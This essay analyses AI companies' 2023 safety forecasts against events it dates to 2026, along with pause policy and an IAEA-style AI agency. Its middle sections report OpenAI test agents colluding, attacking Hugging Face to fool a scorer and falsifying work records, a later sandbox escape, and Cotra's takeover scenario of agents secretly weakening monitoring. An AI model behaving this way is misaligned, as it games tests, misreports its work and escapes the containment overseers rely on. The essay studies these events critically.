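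Anthropic was right that AI would speed up AI research, but whether that will make the transition "especially swift" remains open. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

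### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2023, Microsoft responded to doubts about its safety brakes partly by citing the Alignment Research Center's finding that GPT-4 and Claude could not evade oversight and become hard to shut down. The team that ran those tests later became METR, which in the summer of 2026 was investigating AI agents that had evaded oversight.

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. California has since sued OpenAI over it.

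The agents seem to have been trying to get better test scores. Many of those that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They assumed an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

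The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July, and had to use AI agents they called "often-unreliable" for much of the reading. OpenAI could redact what the investigators published, but they reported no undisclosed redaction that mattered to their conclusions. The main facts seem solid because the investigators had over a thousand records from the agents under investigation. The motives are less certain, since the investigators inferred them largely from what those agents wrote while working.

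None of this contradicts what Microsoft wrote, because Microsoft made no claim about later models. But its reassurance lasted only about three years. The attack also shows that evaluators who run this kind of test on one agent at a time could miss an ability that appears only when hundreds of agents cooperate. The agents in the attack reached goals together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

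The attack did not contradict the other half of Microsoft's reassurance, which was about shutdown. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, so it gives no evidence that they could have resisted being switched off.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack "a warning shot" and reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. The attack was also an unwelcome sign of progress toward OpenAI's ten-year forecast. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on, and AI systems that did the work of a large corporation would have to divide it in a similar way.

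### Did the companies exaggerate?

Two weeks after the February post, Bashir (2023) objected in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet* that ChatGPT and similar systems had "fundamental limitations" that were important barriers to AGI. He also suggested dropping the term "AGI", arguing that when people overload a word without explaining it, they can make "vague statements that sound important, but say little".

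His first objection has held up poorly. The limitations may have been real, but models still improved enormously, and 2023 now looks like a reasonable time to have started planning. His complaint about language remains valid, because OpenAI's definition doesn't make clear whether a system that beats researchers at mathematics but can't run a small office has reached AGI.

The forecasts we can check were about right or too low, whereas they should have turned out too high if the companies were exaggerating AI's power to advertise it. The companies certainly had an incentive to exaggerate, since a company that calls its product a danger to humanity is also telling investors how powerful it is. But Anthropic admitted that its whole picture might be "completely wrongheaded", and OpenAI played down the dangers of the models it was selling.

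In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander accepted that the danger was real and accused OpenAI of doing too little about it. He compared OpenAI to an oil company and asked whether an oil company's interests would lead it to wait for "some final apocalyptic proof" of a crisis, which would never come, so that it never had to stop pumping. The attack on Hugging Face was a serious warning but fell well short of a catastrophe, so a company could always decide that it wasn't final proof.

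Another objection is that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination or fraud. This doesn't fit the Blueprint, where Microsoft discussed biased mortgage decisions and faked videos at some length. It doesn't fit Core Views very well either, since Anthropic had a research program on bias and economic effects.

It fits OpenAI's May post better. OpenAI wrote that "we must mitigate the risks of today's AI technology too", but it described no measures for that technology and wanted it exempt from licences and audits. People who care about present harms could accept everything OpenAI wrote about superintelligence and still object to that exemption. Requiring companies to test for discrimination would not have prevented later inspections of a superintelligence.

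### Extinction

Events have confirmed that AI would improve quickly and that developers could temporarily lose control of capable systems. What has happened so far falls far short of human extinction.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, gave her own opinion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She imagined that agents would next set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer and stronger models. As people handed over more work, the agents might come to control the company, and eventually the governments and armies that depended on its systems.

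One commenter thought most of the ways AI could seize power, such as using biological weapons or robots, would not be available within six months. Another doubted that the agents had gone "rogue" and suggested they were simply trying very hard to complete their task. Cotra herself acknowledged that the agents had not tried very hard to be sneaky.

Her "50%" is a feeling about severity, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. The attack should make people more worried about the early steps in her account, but it is much weaker evidence about the later ones, which also depend on things the attack couldn't show. Agents that cooperate for a few days to beat a test may not cooperate for years to take over a company. After such a scare, developers may watch their agents more closely, or competition may lead them to hand over even more work.

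The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about whether the warnings were right. OpenAI and Anthropic expected the greatest danger from systems more capable than the models of 2023, and mostly from ones more capable than people. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing extinction and someone who thinks it has none would both have expected humanity to survive to December 2026, so neither has much reason to change their mind because it did.

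Cotra's first step is easier to check. In late August 2026, she thought that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation.

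## Whether building the technology is the safer course

OpenAI and Anthropic both thought AI might cause a catastrophe, and both were building it. Neither company saw this as a contradiction, and their reasons overlap enough to write out as one argument:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not any particular company takes part.
2. The outcome will be better if careful developers are among the leaders.
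3. Researchers can learn to make strong AI systems safe only by working on strong AI systems.
4. Releasing models one step at a time lets society adapt.

If all four premises are true, a careful company does more good by building AI than by staying out of it. But the two companies relied on different premises.

| Premise | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will build it | Argued in the May post | Assumed in Core Views |
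| Careful leaders help | In the 2018 Charter, but barely in the 2023 posts | Central |
| Safety research needs strong systems | Yes, from its own experience | Central |
| Release lets society adapt | Central | Not used |

In Core Views, Anthropic wrote that it might have preferred a transition "over centuries rather than years or decades", but had to prepare for what it expected to happen. It later described its strategy as "a calculated bet", in a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika. Anthropic wrote that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. It cited Core Views in support, but Core Views contains only a forecast that progress will probably continue. Because that forecast already includes the work of companies like Anthropic, it doesn't show what would happen if they stopped.

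### Stopping forever and speeding things up

In OpenAI's February post, Altman wrote that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing AGI "forever". Soares thought OpenAI was on track "to get everyone killed", yet he wrote "+1" beside this sentence in the draft. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and more than 130,000 people have signed the call. The prohibition would end once there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe, and strong public support. So some of Altman's firmest opponents don't want to stop development forever either, and their disagreement with him is about the next five or twenty years.

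Scott Alexander's main objection in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* is that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", because the research and money behind them bring dangerous systems closer. The forecast for superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from around 2043 in 2022 to 2031 by early 2023. That left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander suspected the forecasters had overreacted. He compared the situation to one in which environmentalists plan to have solar power ready by 2045, but an oil company then invents a "super-oil" that will flood the world's major cities by 2031.

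This objection holds even if a company is right that somebody will build superintelligence, because the company can still choose whether to make it arrive sooner.

### The case Alexander made for OpenAI

Alexander also guessed at why a sensible company might race now and promise to be careful later. He hadn't asked OpenAI about its reasoning.

Suppose the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones. They can use up that lead by slowing down, but only once. If they wait to do so until models are nearly dangerous, researchers get two more years to study those models, rather than two more years on less important problems such as how to stop chatbots from using offensive language. The careful developers should therefore go at full speed until models are nearly dangerous.

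Whether this is a good trade depends on how much more the later years are worth. Racing that moved superintelligence from 2043 to 2031 would eliminate twelve years. A two-year slowdown at the end would make up for that loss only if each year of the slowdown were worth at least six of the lost years.

Alexander also doubted that anyone could keep a lead. DeepMind had thought it was establishing one, but OpenAI caught up. Google, Facebook and Anthropic then took only a few months to produce language models comparable to OpenAI's, and startups soon matched its image generator.

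However, the idea that the late years of AI development are worth more still seems right. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who had thought that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. By July 2026, the same person thought six extra months might decide the outcome, because AI agents had made the best alignment researchers so much faster. If this is right, the argument now supports slowing down, although it favored speed in 2023.

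Alexander's second guess was about the role of compute in getting from an AI with an IQ of 200 to one with an IQ of 1,000. If people have already found most of the efficient ways to build AI, the weaker system can only improve by getting more chips, which is slow and hard to hide. Otherwise, it might find those methods itself and improve before anyone notices. That would be a reason to do the research now, but it assumes that better methods are running out. METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up for reasons other than compute suggests that they weren't in 2026.

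The last guess was that the world needs a "fire alarm". People laughed when Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to blackmail its users, but governments and companies might finally respond if a stronger AI did something really frightening. It would be better for this to happen five years before the worst danger than five months before. The Hugging Face attack has worked a little like such an alarm, since it led to much of what OpenAI and other companies' staff did in the summer of 2026. Nobody knows how long before the worst danger it came.

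Alexander was skeptical of all three arguments because they depend on so much going right later. Companies would have to become "model citizens" just as their products became most valuable, and governments would have to handle the crisis responsibly. If any of them failed, the world would have used up the time without gaining anything.

### Do careful companies at the front help?

The history of the field is awkward for anyone who thinks building the technology is the safer course. According to Alexander, people who worried about alignment in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race, and hoped DeepMind could go slowly because it had no serious rival. Then Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 to make AI safe, which gave DeepMind a rival. In 2021, some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, also for safety reasons. Each group may have been more careful than the people it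 was worried about, but it also added a competitor.

Matuschak made a similar complaint about Core Views. He said it did not discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other companies, or why those companies would pay attention to the safety work Anthropic published. He asked why the public should trust Anthropic at all instead of demanding "a complete halt to their work". He also quoted Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, who summed up Anthropic's plan as "we are the good guys". In Habryka's account, Anthropic would earn "a seat at the table" by doing a lot of capabilities research, and then behave better than the others once AI became really dangerous.

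Habryka thought the plan could work, but that it depended entirely on the character of Anthropic's leaders, which he could not judge much better than he had judged that of FTX's leaders. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and early investor in Anthropic, had collapsed in a fraud a few months earlier. Alexander also brought up FTX, writing that its people had been likable, that many of them had probably believed in what they were doing, and that he wished he had been more suspicious.

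Anthropic could reply that a company at the frontier learns things that outsiders can't, and that people listen when it reports them. There is some evidence for this. In June 2026 Anthropic published research in which it argued that Claude was already writing most of the code that went into the company's codebase, and that the world had no tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development if this acceleration continued. The following month, more than a thousand people at competing companies signed a statement making nearly the same point, and a little under half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. An academic with the same opinions could hardly have produced that evidence or organized those people, but Anthropic was also helping to cause the acceleration it warned about.

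### Whether safety research has to wait for stronger models

Altman wrote in February that progress on safety and on capabilities often had to come together. Soares agreed that they were often connected, but thought capabilities were far ahead. He wrote that if developers paused, there would be "many years' worth of alignment work" to do on existing models, such as understanding their inner workings. Alignment researchers likewise told Alexander that they had as much work as they could handle. One said that the arguments for speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

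Soares was probably right that researchers had years of work to do on the models of 2023. In Core Views, Anthropic hoped for a complete inspection of a model, and more than three years later nobody has managed one.

But Anthropic was also right that some dangers appear only in stronger systems. Nobody could have watched hundreds of GPT-4 agents organize an attack on another company, because GPT-4 wasn't capable of it. It is still uncertain how much of the work on older models would have carried over to newer ones. If a good method for reading a 2023 model's internals also worked on a 2026 model, a pause in 2023 would have been very valuable. Anthropic doubted that methods would carry over so easily, because it thought large models differed from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways.

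Stronger models can also do some of the safety research themselves, which is one of the best reasons to want them. Altman's draft included a sentence about OpenAI's approach to alignment research, and Soares commented that it "basically doesn't work unless the early systems are already very aligned". Altman deleted the sentence but kept the plan to use AI to find better alignment techniques. Some of the agents in the July attack falsified records of their own work, which makes Soares's worry easier to understand. A research assistant that does this can still be useful where people can check its answers, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, but alignment researchers often don't know what the right answer would look like.

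### Whether release lets society adapt

Altman's argument for gradual release doesn't support releasing models quickly. Alexander pointed out that if society needs time to adapt, a company should release one model, then wait until people have adjusted to it and researchers have learned everything they can from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was about to announce GPT-4 when Alexander wrote. He thought OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it did not do years of research in secret and release everything at once.

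OpenAI can fairly answer that it could have kept its work secret, and that this would have been worse. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, the Senate was questioning Altman about licences, which probably would not have happened if the public had never used a chatbot. But public attention grew much faster than preparation. In July 2026, after three and a half more years of releases, the companies' own staff wrote that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of development.

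Altman also thought an early start would make it easier for developers to coordinate. One reader of the Alignment Forum's copy of the post, *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, thought this was "not completely crazy", but only if companies were really trying to coordinate. The reader said ChatGPT had shortened the time available and made the race worse, and was suspicious of a theory that suited OpenAI so well.

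Soares had a different objection, to the claim in Altman's draft that releasing weaker systems would "avoid" a situation in which developers had one shot to get AI right. He didn't think these releases would help with the problem that concerned him. Developers can correct a weak system because it can't stop them, but the first system that can stop them has to be safe already, however many they have released before it. Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize" in the published post but kept the argument.

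Weaker systems may still give a warning by showing the same tendencies while people can shut them down. The Hugging Face attack gave such a warning, but it came from agents taking an internal test at OpenAI, not from releasing a model. One of the two models behind the agents was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The attack is a better argument for testing strong models under tight control than for selling them.

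Wide release also gives the models to people who want to do harm, which worried Matuschak more than technical failures of alignment did. Soares expected early AGI to be powerful enough to give its owner an advantage over the entire world, so he compared equal access to it with "a nuclear bomb in every household". Altman thought access would spread power and bring in new ideas, which was a reasonable hope for models like GPT-4 but much less reasonable for the kind of system Soares described.

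### Would a slowdown need global surveillance?

In the May post, OpenAI wrote that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime". This is plausible for a permanent ban, because as the cost of building it fell, inspectors would eventually have to watch almost everyone.

A temporary slowdown is different, because governments could gain several years by inspecting a small number of very large data centers. Suppose inspectors watch only projects with more than 1% of the compute that the leaders use, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A group just below the limit would then take a little over four years to reach the level at which the leaders had stopped. Cheaper chips would shorten this time. It would probably get longer if the leaders also did less research, because they find many of the better methods.

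OpenAI must have believed something like this, because it suggested a yearly limit on capability growth in the same post. Its point about surveillance is a good argument against trying to ban superintelligence forever, but it doesn't show that developers have to go as fast as they can.

A slowdown is in one way harder to enforce than a ban. A ban makes any large training run a violation, while a slowdown requires inspectors to know how much each run improves a model. That may be especially hard to measure when AI systems inside a company are doing most of the research. But inspectors would only have to measure it inside a few companies, without monitoring the whole world. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

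### What the companies' staff asked for in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, all from companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

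The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. Society "may need the option to buy time", but every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions the world would need to control the pace of automated AI research.

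The signers discussed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and found that they wanted to be able to pause later rather than to pause now.

The signers also disagreed about how they might use the tools. Mowshowitz quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future, or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who also signed opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. One count on the first evening, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Many employees who hadn't signed may not have seen the statement yet, and unusually many senior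 researchers did sign, but it would be wrong to treat the statement as the opinion of the whole industry.

Soares called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but complained about its opening, which says that a better future "is not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately. Mowshowitz replied that getting so many signatures required vaguer language.

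The bridge comparison is powerful, but it leaves out the signers' concern that if one company stops building AI, another may build a more dangerous system and take its place. A town deciding whether to close its bridge has no such competitor to worry about.

In early September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published an appeal on the New York State Assembly website (2026) calling on all frontier developers to set up a framework for pacing by mutual agreement "immediately", without waiting for the federal government.

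### OpenAI pauses its training

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all slowed down. If AI companies were in that position, none would slow down without an agreement.

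OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested smaller ones. It reported "great cost and delays" from its new security measures. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much compute as the work it was checking. Axios wrote in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity.

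Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused, stopping training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

OpenAI's new measures lasted about a month. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access got out of its test environment and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. Carroll wrote that the company would not resume any use of its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems further. OpenAI's conditions for resuming were confirming the repair and making additional attempts to break it.

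The September escape is mixed evidence for a strategy of learning from each failure. OpenAI had corrected its mistakes after July and still failed within weeks, but this failure was much smaller than the July attack, and OpenAI disclosed it within a week. Kahn adds that the research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend, so the known escape may not have been the only one.

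Constantin reports that OpenAI later said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI gave this as a reason for developers to agree on shared limits, so it had an interest in emphasizing the competitive harm, which Constantin does not quantify. Still, OpenAI did pause without any agreement, which contradicts the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma.

OpenAI probably stopped because carrying on would also have been risky for the company, since another attack could have brought lawsuits and new restrictions. A company's own interests may therefore make it pause for a few weeks after a security failure, but they are much less likely to make it slow down for a year so that everyone else can catch up. Altman wrote in February 2023 that slowing down might be important for that purpose, even if the technical problems didn't require it. No company has yet done so. Axios' *OpenAI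 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

### Evidence that could change minds

The case for building would be stronger if a company with a clear lead gave up several months of that lead for safety research, and its rivals spent those months on safety research too. It would also be stronger if other companies adopted a safety method that researchers could only have developed on a frontier model. That would answer Matuschak's question about whether anyone else would pay attention.

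The critics would have a stronger case if companies kept resuming training before meeting their own conditions, or if serious failures kept returning within weeks of each repair while the models grew more capable. A single pause that ended because a competitor was about to release a better model would badly damage the idea that careful leaders make the race safer.

A pause is hard to judge if nobody knows in advance what should trigger it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers could pause together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AI companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Almost everyone can agree to that, because "sufficiently" leaves the threshold undefined. Alexander had asked OpenAI for firmer triggers in 2023, comparing them to an oil company making a legally binding promise to change course at exactly 1.5 degrees of warming.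 Despite his objections to the February post, he wanted people to thank OpenAI for it and help turn it into similarly firm commitments.

Governments could test the claim about surveillance fairly cheaply. In September 2026 the public knew about OpenAI's pause mainly because OpenAI had announced it. If inspectors with access to data on a company's chips and electricity could confirm such a pause themselves, rival companies and countries would have much less reason to believe that they can't slow down together.

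## Whether an agency modelled on the IAEA could govern AI

Inspectors can't confirm that a company has stopped training unless somebody has the right to send them in. In the May post, OpenAI proposed giving that right to "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". OpenAI didn't explain how the IAEA works, and the IAEA has narrower duties and fewer powers than the agency OpenAI wanted for AI.

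### How the IAEA works

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the United Nations in December 1953, and its statute came into force in July 1957. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined at the start and continued to build nuclear weapons. Under the statute, the agency helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming in exchange for a promise not to use that help for military purposes.

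Inspectors enter a country under a safeguards agreement between the agency and that state. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their civilian programs. The five members the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) have no such duty and open only the sites they choose. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

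The inspectors' basic method is bookkeeping. Each plant declares how much uranium or plutonium it holds, and they check whether the sums come out:

*missing material = (opening stock + deliveries) − (shipments + closing stock)*

If a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg, it should have 410 kg left. If inspectors measure 408 kg, the missing 2 kg could be stolen plutonium, plutonium stuck in the pipes or an error in the scales. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the rough amount someone would need for a bomb, so a 2 kg gap is worth investigating. The method is less reliable in a very large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also seals containers, puts cameras in storage rooms, takes samples and compares the plant's records with the state's reports.

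The IAEA can't find undeclared nuclear material just by checking a state's records. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them look for traces of undeclared work, but only in states that accept it.

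When inspectors find a breach, the case goes to the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries. The board can tell the state to correct the problem. It can also withdraw the agency's help and report the state to the UN Security Council. Only the council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

The IAEA detected a problem in North Korea early but could not stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992 inspectors noticed that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. It refused them access to two more sites, and the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. After years of negotiation, North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

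### OpenAI's proposal beside the real agency

| | The IAEA | OpenAI's agency in the May post |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Nuclear material, by weight | Compute and energy use |
| What triggers inspection | Having nuclear material in a civilian program, under an agreement | Passing a threshold of capability or resources, with no figure |
| Whom it inspects | States, which must open their companies' plants | "Any effort" above the threshold, in practice mostly companies |
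| What it checks | Whether material is missing or undeclared | Whether a system meets safety standards |
| What it can do about a breach | Withdraw its own help and report the state | Restrict deployment and require better security |
| Who enforces its decisions | The Security Council and individual states | Not stated |
| What members get in return | Help with civilian nuclear technology | Not stated |

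OpenAI asked for a stronger body than the IAEA. The IAEA publishes reactor safety standards, but national regulators decide whether a reactor may operate. OpenAI wanted the AI agency to be able to "place restrictions on degrees of deployment", which would make it both an inspector and a safety regulator.

An IAEA inspector with a good enough scale can check whether all the plutonium is where the plant reported it. Deciding whether an AI model is safe to deploy takes judgment, and the companies' own researchers still disagree about how to judge it. An AI agency could probably begin with questions closer to the inspector's, such as how many chips a company owns and whether it started a large training run without telling anyone.

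States accept IAEA inspectors partly because they get help with civilian nuclear technology in return. OpenAI's 2023 plan offered countries nothing except a safer world. That may be worth more than a research reactor, but a country can benefit from it without joining.

### Chips in place of uranium

Chips have some of the qualities that make uranium easy to control. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, training a frontier model takes an enormous number of them, and the data centres that house them use as much electricity as a town. An agency could keep a register of chips from the factory onward, much as the IAEA tracks nuclear fuel from plant to plant.

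However, a register of chips doesn't show what people do with them. The same chips can train a dangerous model one day and answer customers' questions the next, and the training leaves no material for inspectors to weigh. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes this as the main difficulty with enforcement, because inspectors can examine an enrichment plant, but outsiders can see little of what happens in a data center.

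Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a full account of each training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the account matched the chips' records. Inspectors could choose chips at random, so they would not have to check many. If a secret project used 1% of all registered chips, the chance of missing it in *n* checks would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 300 checks, however many chips are registered. The scheme works only if nobody can tamper with the records and few chips go unregistered.

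Mauricio Baker compared this problem with nuclear arms control in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker concluded that enough preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors had already managed. That preparation would include secure ways to check hardware without exposing a company's secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could tighten once they were willing.

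Little of that preparation seems to have happened. In February 2026, Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* drew on the International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, to conclude that no credible mechanism existed to verify companies' claims about their training runs, capabilities or safety measures. The scholarly case is that verification looks feasible, but that somebody would have to start building it well before a treaty needed it.

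### Copies, companies and the countries in the lead

Bookkeeping can reveal the theft of 25 kg of enriched uranium because the plant is left 25 kg short, but no bookkeeping will reveal that a thief has copied a model's weights, because the company still has them. Nuclear inspectors have always had to accept that bomb designs can leak, but a design is useless without the material. Copied weights are a finished product, which can run on far fewer chips than it took to train the original.

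Security is much more important for an AI agency than counting. The agency would have to insist on strong security before a developer trained a dangerous model, because afterwards it might have no way to recover stolen copies. OpenAI included "levels of security" among the things its proposed authority could control.

Companies own many of the plants that the IAEA inspects, and the state has to let the inspectors in. The United States could likewise promise inspectors access to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics of the analogy often point out that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the bomb, but this difference therefore matters less than it seems to.

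A more serious difference is that the nuclear system puts the heaviest duties on countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would instead have to inspect the leading developers, which for now means American companies first and Chinese ones second. The treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles are a better precedent for that than the IAEA. They worked for decades between enemies, but both sides had to want them, and each could count the other's missiles from space.

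### A threshold that stands still

As Microsoft warned in the Blueprint, a compute threshold gets easier to stay under as methods improve. If the compute needed for a certain ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a developer needs

*C(t) = C(0) / rᵗ*

Epoch AI estimated from language models released up to 2023 that the computation needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year. An agency that inspects every training run of 10²⁶ operations or more would cover a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the same capability will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three, which is about one twenty-seventh of the threshold. The agency would not inspect a run that small.

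Epoch AI estimated the halving time at five to fourteen months, so after three years the developer would need between about 7 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Even the higher figure is about a sixth of the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A threshold of 10²⁶, about five times as much, would have looked high when OpenAI published the May post, but an agency that had chosen it could have missed most of the models Anthropic released three years later. McCandlish's remark also makes the forum guess of about 10²⁷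 operations for Claude Mythos Preview look doubtful, though that model could be an exception.

The agency would need to lower its threshold every year. If the threshold fell threefold each year, by the third year the agency would be inspecting runs as small as 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which many more organizations can afford. Eventually it would have to either inspect hundreds of harmless projects, which OpenAI wanted to avoid, or leave some capable ones uninspected.

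An agency that always monitored the world's ten largest AI projects would not have to set a size threshold. Those projects benefit from better methods too, so the agency would still detect most new dangers early, though it could not contain them for long.

### Did the IAEA fail?

The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, objected more bluntly a month after the May post. It wrote that "we're already doomed" if the alarmists are right about AI and try to fix it "with an IAEA-style solution".

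Iraq and North Korea give that view some support. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, and more than sixty years later nine do. The IAEA wasn't the only reason, since American alliances and the cost of a bomb also kept countries from building one. Still, inspections made cheating slower, more expensive and more likely to be discovered, and they let countries that didn't want a bomb prove it to their neighbors.

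The objection is strongest as a claim about what follows if the alarmists are right. The world has survived nine nuclear powers because none of them has used a bomb since 1945. It might not survive even one superintelligence that nobody controlled. Anyone who expects that needs an agency with a much better record than the IAEA's, but someone who mainly fears accidents on the scale of the Hugging Face attack could be content with an agency that caught most of them.

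A procedure of reports, meetings and votes would also have to run far faster for AI than it ever has for plutonium. North Korea first tested a nuclear bomb 13 years after the IAEA had reported it to the Security Council, and diplomats used some of those years well. METR observed Anthropic's rate of progress double in less than two years.

### Altman's proposals in 2026

Altman continued to propose such an agency. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told delegates that the world "urgently" needed something like the IAEA for AI that could respond quickly to changing circumstances.

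Just Security agreed with the aim but argued that nobody could wait through the "decade-long ratification arc" that had produced the IAEA. That description is a little unfair, since the agency's statute took under four years from Eisenhower's speech. It took eleven years counting from 1946, when the first American plan for international control of atomic energy began to fail, and broad safeguards came only in the 1970s.

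The article proposed a modest alternative in which national AI safety institutes, including a Chinese one, would exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI system caused harm across borders. Countries would also agree to notify one another of incidents, an arrangement similar to nuclear hotlines that could be set up within months and without a new treaty body. Its example was xAI's chatbot Grok, which in December 2025 was producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualized images an hour, some of them of children. Regulators in a dozen jurisdictions reacted within days, but each could act only within its own, and xAI blocked the images only where they were illegal. The article argued that governments that could not coordinate over something nearly everyone condemned were unlikely to coordinate over the pace of AI research.

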